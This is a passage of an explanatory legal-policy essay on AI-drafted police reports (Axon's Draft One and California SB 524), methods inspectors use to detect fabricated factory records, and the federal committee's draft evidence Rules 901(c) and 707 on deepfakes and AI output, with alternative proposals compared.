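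Leaving drafts out of Rule 17a-4 makes sense when the same people write the draft and the final record. But software now writes the first version of some official records, including police reports. Draft One, made by the body camera company Axon, drafts a report from the audio recorded by an officer's camera. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reports that some understaffed police departments use it to save time, and that Axon says it halves report-writing time.

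Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer produces a report from a recording. Software transcribes the audio, and the officer can ask for a draft five minutes after the recording stops. She selects the type of incident and the length, and can add details by speaking or typing. The draft contains marked gaps for facts missing from the audio. She edits the text, then types her name under a statement that the report matches her recollection.

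The software uses only sound, so it misses whatever nobody said aloud and may include things that were not part of the incident. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) mentions a report from Heber City, Utah, in which software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background.

A small mistake is more dangerous than the frog, which nobody would believe. EFF, a digital rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, raises the case of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that he is listening. If the draft turns this into an admission and the officer doesn't notice, the admission goes into the signed report. At a trial eight months later, the officer may not remember whether she or the software wrote it.

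The recording, the software's draft and the signed report could each count as the original. The recording is the best evidence of what people said, because it existed before anyone interpreted it. The signed report is the officer's own account, including what she saw outside the camera's range. The draft is poor evidence of the event, but comparing it with the signed report shows which words she added, removed or kept.

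When EFF investigated Axon's Draft One, the software did not save its drafts. An Axon product manager had explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any narrative written with AI. Their refusal avoids the question of who wrote what only if officers admit to using the software, because the finished text may look the same either way.

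California now requires police to keep the draft. Senate Bill 524, which the state enacted in 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026, as Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, explain. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police agency must

- name each AI program in the report and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it
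- have the officer sign that the facts are true and correct
- keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report
- keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer should not be able to treat the software's mistake as something she said. The visible notice also makes the reports easier to find. The sheriff of Palm Beach County, Florida, who already required such a notice, used a keyword search to find more than 3,000 Draft One reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce a list. Utah requires a notice and a certificate of accuracy, and California also requires that the draft be kept, according to EFF.

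Axon has added a setting, off by default, that stores the original draft so that police in California can comply with the law. Another setting deletes the draft when the agency deletes the recording. An agency that keeps reports longer than recordings would break the law by using that second setting, and Axon advises such agencies against it.

The system does not store what the officer typed or dictated for the draft. Suppose she types that the suspect reached for his waistband. The sentence appears in the stored draft, which the law defines as text produced "solely by artificial intelligence". If nobody mentioned the waistband on the recording, a defence lawyer cannot tell whether the officer supplied it or the software made it up. The log records only that she added something. The law should require the system to store her notes, which would take almost no space.

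Axon's other safeguards test whether the officer read the draft. An agency can have the software insert absurd sentences that she must delete before submitting the report, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels. It can also require her to change a minimum of 10% to 40% of the words, though moving words around counts as a change. She could do both without playing the recording. The important check is comparing the draft with the recording. The law requires agencies to record which footage the software used, but doesn't itself require them to keep that footage as long as the report.

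### Inspecting records that agree with each other

Suppose a factory made 30 batches of a drug last year but claims to have made 40. Software can write records for the other ten, with weights that vary naturally, plausible working hours and no contradictions. Reading the records more carefully may not expose the fabrication, so the inspector has to compare them with other evidence.

An inspector can start by arriving without notice. If the records show a batch in production that morning, she should find people and machines making it. She can also note what she sees and return a month later to check it against what the factory recorded for that day. If the staff record work they didn't do on one day in five, a single surprise visit has a 20% chance of falling on such a day, and three visits have a 49% chance of including at least one. An announced visit may find nothing wrong, because the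 staff will do the work that day.

The FDA tried short-notice and unannounced inspections in India from late 2013 to 2015. The American journalist Katherine Eban reported that the share of inspections with the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%. Some of the rise may reflect which factories the agency chose, but surprise seems unlikely to make a good factory look bad. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad, where factories had often been given weeks to prepare. Inspecting remotely, by asking for files or a video tour, is cheaper but loses much of the advantage of surprise.

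Next, the inspector can check the instruments. A typical laboratory measures a drug's strength with a chromatograph, a machine that separates a sample into its ingredients. Its software stores the raw signal from each run, and the machine may count its runs. If the database has 900 results but the machine has made only 600 runs, someone has to explain the other 300. This check is useful but not decisive, because the factory controls the machine and could run an old sample again under a new label. A service engineer's note of the counter, kept by the machine's manufacturer, would be better evidence.

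American drug makers must also keep reserve samples of each batch, so the inspector can ask for tablets from the ten suspicious batches. The factory could relabel tablets from another batch, but it would have to do so for every batch she might choose.

The supplier's records are the hardest check for a factory to evade. If each batch needs 50 kilograms of the active ingredient, 40 batches need 2,000. If the supplier's books show deliveries of only 1,500 kilograms, and the factory's stock was the same at the start and end of the year, the factory used enough for only 30 batches. If it made all 40 from that amount, each tablet would contain about three quarters of the stated dose, and testing tablets bought from a pharmacy would reveal it. The factory could defeat the comparison by buying ingredient it didn't need or by recruiting the supplier, but both cost money. The inspector must also get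 the supplier's address independently, as an auditor must when writing to a bank.

However, an inspector has to make the request. The SEC's inspector general examined why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. Records that Madoff gave SEC staff showed about $2.5 billion of large-company shares held for one group of funds on 31 January 2005. The Depository Trust Company, which holds most American shares on behalf of brokers, had less than $18 million of such shares in Madoff's account that day. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators the account number and expected them to call the company the following Monday. They never checked, and the fraud went on until December 2008.

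## Amending the rules of evidence

Unlike regulators, who can send inspectors to look for false records, courts mostly wait for the parties to raise doubts, so proposals to amend the rules of evidence concern which party has to prove something, how much proof is enough, and whether the judge or the jury decides. The most detailed proposals come from the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which has worked on AI since 2023 and has drafted two rules. Rule 901(c) would apply when one side claims an item is a deepfake. Rule 707 would apply to output that both sides agree came from AI, such as a facial recognition match.

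### Draft Rule 901(c)

Under the current rules, the landlord's video goes to the jury if a reasonable juror could find it genuine. The draft amendment would keep that standard for most evidence and raise it for a few items. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the committee's chair, includes the text of the draft and draft minutes of the committee's May meeting.

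If the tenant claimed that generative AI fabricated all or part of the video, he would have to give the judge evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If he did, the landlord would have to persuade the judge that the video is more likely than not authentic. The judge would weigh the evidence on both sides, including whether the landlord's brother is telling the truth. A judge applying the present standard is not supposed to do this.

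The tenant would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge excused him. Members agreed in May that the notice need not be in writing, so raising the point at a pretrial conference could be enough. The draft covers documents as well as recordings, including items that need no outside proof under Rule 902, such as newspapers. It does not cover a fake that a party openly offers as a fake. If the judge admits the video, the tenant can still argue to the jury that it is fake, just as a defendant can argue that police forced a confession that the judge has admitted.

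The biggest change concerns witnesses. Testimony from a witness with knowledge is enough today. A draft note to the rule explains that such testimony would not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because the witness "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake. This is a good reason to discount a neighbour who recognises the tenant's face and the hallway, but a poor one to discount the brother, who says he filmed the kick. He could be lying or have missed a small edit, but he can hardly be mistaken about whether he held the phone. The note would be better if it distinguished people who recognise what a recording shows from people who made it.

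### One video under both rules

Suppose the landlord has only the copy that came through the messaging app, and his brother swears that he filmed it.

| What the tenant offers | What the landlord adds | Present rule | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "deepfake" | Nothing | The jury sees the video | The jury sees the video |
| A sworn statement that he was not there | Nothing | The jury sees it | It depends on whether the judge accepts the statement as enough and, if so, whether she believes the brother |
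| His employer's door log, which puts him at work 20 miles away | Nothing | The jury sees it | The judge probably excludes it |
| The same log | A neighbour's doorbell footage of the tenant arriving | The jury sees it | The judge probably admits it |

The two rules give different results mainly when the tenant has solid evidence of manipulation and the landlord has only a witness. Capra, who drafts the committee's proposals, told members about a federal case in Virginia in which a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. He thought the draft would have changed that result. The draft would not have helped Max Amyda in Iowa, because he offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video of him.

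The second row is the least certain, and the minutes record some disagreement about it. Furman suggested that a defendant might meet the requirement fairly easily, such as by swearing that he was not the person in a video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find such evidence sufficient. For a tenant who cannot pay an examiner, whether a sworn denial is enough matters more than anything else in the draft.

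The higher standard is also less strict than it sounds. In the invented figures used earlier, 78 people challenged a recording on oath and gave a reason, and 18 of the recordings were fake. A judge who knew only these figures should admit all 78 recordings, including the fakes, because each is 77% likely to be genuine, which is more likely than not.

If she also had the detector results from the earlier example, she would exclude the 22 flagged recordings and admit only two fakes, but six honest people would lose their evidence. If heavy compression weakened the detector, even a flagged recording would be more likely genuine than not, so she would again admit everything. A real judge might hold the lack of better proof against the landlord, since he has the burden. The draft therefore helps only if someone can produce evidence that separates fakes from genuine recordings.

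### Facts that would support a challenge

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked in May how anyone could make the first showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but said there would be other signs, such as which device the item came from. Brinsa reports that Capra proposed adding a list of eight supporting facts to the note in a memo of 15 September.

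| Fact on Capra's list | Whether the tenant could show it without an expert |
|---|---|
| Missing or odd metadata | Sometimes, if he has the file and free software |
| Inconsistent time stamps | Sometimes |
| Unexplained edits or traces of compression | Rarely |
| No native file, only a copy | Yes, by asking for the native file |
| Gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper | Yes, by asking who held the file |
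| Glitches in the sound or its timing | Only if the fake is crude |
| The proponent's known use of generative AI tools | Perhaps, from messages or public posts |
| Independent evidence that contradicts the item | Yes, if someone kept a record |

This answers much of Shapiro's question, because a perfect picture does not repair a gap in custody or change an employer's door log. But the facts differ greatly in strength, and the list would be more useful if it ranked them. Suppose the native file is missing for 80 of every 100 genuine videos in small disputes, because people forward clips and replace their phones, and for 95 of every 100 fakes. A missing file then makes a fake only about 1.2 times as likely. If independent records contradict 30 of every 100 fakes and 1 of every 100 genuine videos, a contradiction makes a fake 30 times as likely. (These numbers are invented.)

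If a judge treated any one fact on the list as enough, she would open an inquiry into most videos that people send each other. Requiring several might lead her to reject a tenant's challenge that rested on one strong fact. The proponent's use of AI tools seems the weakest item, since a landlord who has a chatbot write his letters is no more likely to have forged a video.

### Disagreement within the committee

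The committee had discussed deepfakes at six meetings before May 2026 and largely agreed on what a rule should require, but disagreed about whether to have one. Those who wanted to wait pointed out that only 15 of the judges who answered the survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, that offering a fake is already a crime, and that courts have long dealt with forged signatures. Shapiro added that a special rule might encourage people to allege deepfakes, which would delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely.

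Furman thought deepfakes differed from older forgeries because they are easy to make and hard to detect, and because a recording of someone doing something has an outsized effect on a jury. The federal defenders' representative wanted to publish the draft for comment, arguing that the problem would reach federal courts. Furman also thought it might appear first in state courts, for example in family cases, and many states copy the federal rules. According to Brinsa, a Virginia state judge has said that faked pictures are especially common in family disputes.

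The survey makes the case for waiting look stronger than it is, because it counted challenges rather than fakes. It is reasonable to wait for real cases before choosing the wording, but amendments take so long that starting early has little downside. Even if the committee had published the draft in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028. At a meeting in November 2024, Shapiro herself had favoured keeping a deepfake rule "in the bullpen", according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. By May 2026 her department held that the existing rules were adequate and the draft was not ready for publication.

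One member also worried that the draft would treat prosecution and defence differently, and imagined a defendant surprising prosecutors at trial with a deepfake of a cooperating witness. Capra replied that the draft would leave prosecutors better off there, because they could demand a stronger showing of authenticity. He is right if they can find some evidence of fabrication during the trial. The notice requirement would not help them, because it binds the party challenging an item, not the party offering it.

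Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that supervises this one, asked why the stricter treatment should apply only to fakes made with generative AI. Capra answered that other forgeries are easier to detect, and that a wider rule would unsettle areas such as the authentication of social media posts. But Dever's question is a strong one, because the tenant may be able to show that the video is false without knowing what software made it. Nobody has shown that AI made the false recording in *Hernandez*, and the 22-minute gap in the *Belt* footage could be made by simple deletion. A rule that covered any kind of fabrication, but only in photographs, sound and video, would leave most of the law on social media alone and avoid disputes over what counts as generative AI.

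The definition in the draft needs work. It comes from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and one member said he could not tell what the definition covered.

### Draft Rule 707

Suppose the building manager runs the doorbell footage through a face-matching program and gets a 97% match with the tenant. She can use the program but doesn't know how it works. If an expert gave that opinion, Rule 702 would require the landlord to show that the method was reliable. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when the manager reads out the result, or when a technician certifies it under Rule 902(13).

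Draft Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to the output itself. The landlord would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the program reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The landlord would have to give the tenant notice. The rule would exempt facts that courts accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.

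Under the draft note, the judge would consider whether the training data represented people like the tenant, whether anyone had tested the program in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. If nobody can explain how the program reached its answer, she should usually exclude the answer, unless an expert can show how the program's makers trained it and that its error rate is low.

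In August 2025 the committee published an earlier version that covered "machine-generated" evidence and exempted simple scientific instruments. Of the 59 written comments received by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers were also sceptical at the first public hearing, where five witnesses testified.

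The Justice Department wrote that the rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" and included a full-page diagram to show that existing rules already apply to AI evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In May, Shapiro told the committee that the department would rather have no Rule 707. She said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that the definition of AI might cover technologies that courts use routinely.

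The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free-market causes, objected from the other direction, arguing in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. Other critics feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage lawyers to offer it that way. The redraft largely addresses this concern by normally requiring an expert. Capra also offered a version that required an expert to testify before the jury in every case, but members preferred the more flexible version.

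Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that such evidence was already appearing in her colleagues' cases. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from the output of an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers who knows whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge could now admit the AI tool's output through a lay witness without any test of reliability.

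The defenders have the better argument about the gap, because nobody at the meeting identified a rule that clearly covers the building manager. The department is right that judges can often manage without such a rule, as the judge in *Gogic* did when excluding the spreadsheets, but only if they think to ask where the output came from.

Rule 707 could also hurt the tenant. If he runs the landlord's video through a free detector and prints a result of "94% likely AI", he would ordinarily need an expert before the jury could see the printout. That is probably right, because detectors do badly on compressed video. The judge could arguably still consider the printout when deciding whether the tenant had shown enough to open an inquiry under Rule 901(c), because Rule 104(a) frees judges from most of the evidence rules when they decide what to admit. A committee that adopted both drafts should settle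 this in a note.

### Changes to Rule 104

In May the committee also approved amendments to Rule 104, which divides these decisions between judge and jury, and recommended publishing them for comment. Both votes were unanimous.

The change to Rule 104(a) would write into the text the preponderance standard that the Supreme Court has required since *Bourjaily v. United States* in 1987. The new sentence would apply "unless otherwise provided in these rules". Rule 901(a) sets its own, lower standard, so the landlord's video should still need only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine.

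The change to Rule 104(b) would drop conditional relevance, the idea that some evidence matters only if another fact is true. Ronald Allen, a law professor at Northwestern, told the committee that all evidence depends on other facts in this way. He described a prison fight in which the defendant wanted to prove that guards had put on leather gloves before coming to his cell. Everyone in that prison town knew the gloves meant that the guards expected a fight. Jurors in Chicago would need a witness to explain this, but the gloves are equally relevant in both places.

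Under the new text, the judge would ask whether a juror could reasonably find an item relevant, and could draw on common knowledge, which now includes the fact that videos are easy to fake. This should make little difference to the landlord's video, because a reasonable juror could know that and still believe the brother. The Rule 104 changes clarify the law on who decides, but they would not make it harder to get a forgery admitted.

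### The pause, and the meeting in Boston

The committee decided in May not to publish either AI rule, planning to hear first from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that Rule 707 was then more than three years from taking effect, at the earliest. Brinsa reports that Furman considered a year's delay reasonable to get the deepfake rule right.

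The experts spoke in Boston on 15 October and disagreed about whether anyone will be able to detect fakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project because of the burden on litigators, the difficulty of defining AI, and the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology.

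Shelving Rule 901(c) would be close to the committee's original plan, which was to keep the rule ready but hold it until courts needed it. But Rule 707 had already been through public comment, and the defenders say the evidence it concerns is in their cases now. Shelving both would also leave the states without a federal model to copy.

### Other ways to write the rule

Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm proposed a version with the same first step as the committee's, in which the challenger must show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the item. The proponent must then show that the item's probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove something, outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger, according to NAPCO. Capra did not like this proposal, e-Discovery Team reported in 2024.

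A little algebra shows how the balancing test could work. Let *p* be the chance that the video is genuine, *V* the value to the case of seeing a genuine video, and *H* the harm of being misled by a fake one. The judge should admit the video if

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If the value of a genuine video equals the harm of being misled by a fake, the judge should admit the video when *p*, the probability that it is genuine, is above 50%, which is the committee's standard. If the harm is three times the value, as it might be in a criminal trial, *p* must be above 75%. The balancing test therefore lets a judge require a higher probability when a fake would do more harm. But she has to estimate that harm, and judges' estimates will vary widely. A genuine video of the tenant kicking the door would also badly damage his case, and a judge might wrongly count that as prejudice. The committee's standard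 is cruder but easier to apply consistently.

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, wants judges rather than juries to decide whether such evidence is authentic, because she thinks jurors cannot spot deepfakes. She told Law360 that the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand" (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). She sent the committee a revised proposal (Delfino, 2025) that tried to balance rigorous authentication against the burden on litigants.

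People in experiments do little better than chance at spotting fakes, and nothing suggests that judges are more accurate. Unlike jurors, though, a judge can order someone to hand over the phone, hear an expert without the jury, and learn from one case to the next. But if jurors had to accept her ruling, a defendant could not argue to them that the main evidence against him was false. The committee's draft avoids this problem by letting both the judge and the jury decide.

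Another option is to require support from a second source for every recording. *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Capra, 2024) discusses a corroboration requirement among the early proposals. A New York Assembly bill would similarly bar evidence created by AI unless independent evidence substantially supported it. Because the bill's wording covers evidence created by AI, a party who insists that a video is real may argue that the bill does not apply.

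Others, such as Riana Pfefferkorn, would rather rely on the existing rules. She published this view in 2020 and still holds it, according to Starling Lab (2026). In the meantime, the law firm Baker Botts advises lawyers to bring up AI evidence early in a case.

A different model comes from England, where Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment of March 2026 would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She had systems like Horizon in mind. For recordings, the amendment would have to require authenticity as well as reliability, because a phone that works perfectly can store a fake. Its main feature, that the person who objects does not have to produce any evidence first, would still apply.

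### What the states have done

Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it in court. A judge can punish a lawyer for contempt for offering evidence without disclosing that it is false or artificially manipulated, if the lawyer knew this or should have known it after reasonable checks.

This is a sensible law because the landlord's lawyer, unlike the tenant, can ask the landlord for the phone, look at when the clip arrived in the photo library, and question the brother in private. These checks take little effort and happen before anyone objects. But a clever client can deceive his lawyer, and people without lawyers, like the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, have no such duty.

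California's Senate Bill 11 would have had the state's Judicial Council review how AI affects evidence and develop any court rules that judges needed. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In January 2025, the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence had draft versions of its own Rules 707 and 901 (2025). New York became stricter in 2026 without a new rule, when its highest court rejected the clips from the hacked camera.

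### Three hard cases

Three situations test these proposals: a fake that nobody suspects, an opponent who cannot afford an expert, and a guilty person who falsely calls a genuine recording a deepfake.

| Proposal | A fake nobody suspects | An opponent with little money | A false deepfake defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rule and wait for cases | It gets in | He can argue to the jury, but the jury sees the video | The judge rejects it, though a juror may still have doubts |
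| Draft Rule 901(c) | It gets in | He does well only if a sworn denial is enough | A bare claim fails, but a false sworn statement may force the proponent to prove the item |
| Grossman and Grimm's balancing | It gets in | As under Rule 901(c) | As under Rule 901(c), with more room for the judge's discretion |
| The judge decides (Delfino) | It gets in unless the judge has her own doubts | He depends on the judge's time and skill | It ends with the judge's ruling if jurors must accept it |
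| Corroboration for every recording | The judge often excludes it | He need not object at all | It has little room, but honest people with a single recording lose it |
| Lawyers must check (Louisiana) | The lawyer may catch it, if there is one | He benefits at no cost | It has no direct effect |
| A challenge is enough (England, adapted) | It gets in | He only has to object | The liar can force the proponent to prove the item for free |

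The false deepfake defence is the case that the present rules handle best. *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, from Tech Policy Press, reports that attempts to use it in court have failed, and the Iowa court's refusal to act on speculation in *Amyda* fits that pattern. This is a reason not to remove every burden on objecting, as the English model would. Lawyers' fees and the risk of trying the judge's patience discourage some false objections, but they do little to deter a defendant who faces ten years in prison.

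Requiring corroboration for every recording would exclude far more genuine recordings than requiring it only for challenged ones, and would exclude few additional fakes. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 1,000 damaging recordings are fake. If a second source supports 70% of the genuine recordings and only 10% of the fakes, requiring corroboration for all of them would exclude 18 fakes and 294 genuine recordings. If judges required it only after a sworn denial and a reason, they would apply it to 18 fakes and 60 genuine recordings, and would exclude about 16 fakes and 18 genuine recordings.

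This supports a rule close to the committee's draft, with two changes. The note should make clear that a sworn denial with a specific reason can be enough to open an inquiry, and the rule should also cover recordings faked without AI. Once an inquiry opens, the proponent should normally have to produce the native file or outside support, if either is available.

But the example assumes that every victim of a fake objects. If only half did, because the rest had no lawyer or did not know they could, judges would exclude about 8 of the 20 fakes instead of 16. No version of Rule 901(c) can fix this, because the rule applies only when a party objects.

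A court could extend Louisiana's idea to people without lawyers by using a one-page form. Anyone offering a recording would state under penalty of perjury who made it, on what device, how they got it, and whether they still have the original file. In a dispute with a tenant, the form would take an honest landlord less than five minutes. A landlord could still lie on it, but he would have to commit to a story before he knew what a neighbour's doorbell camera had recorded, and the tenant would know which phone to ask for.
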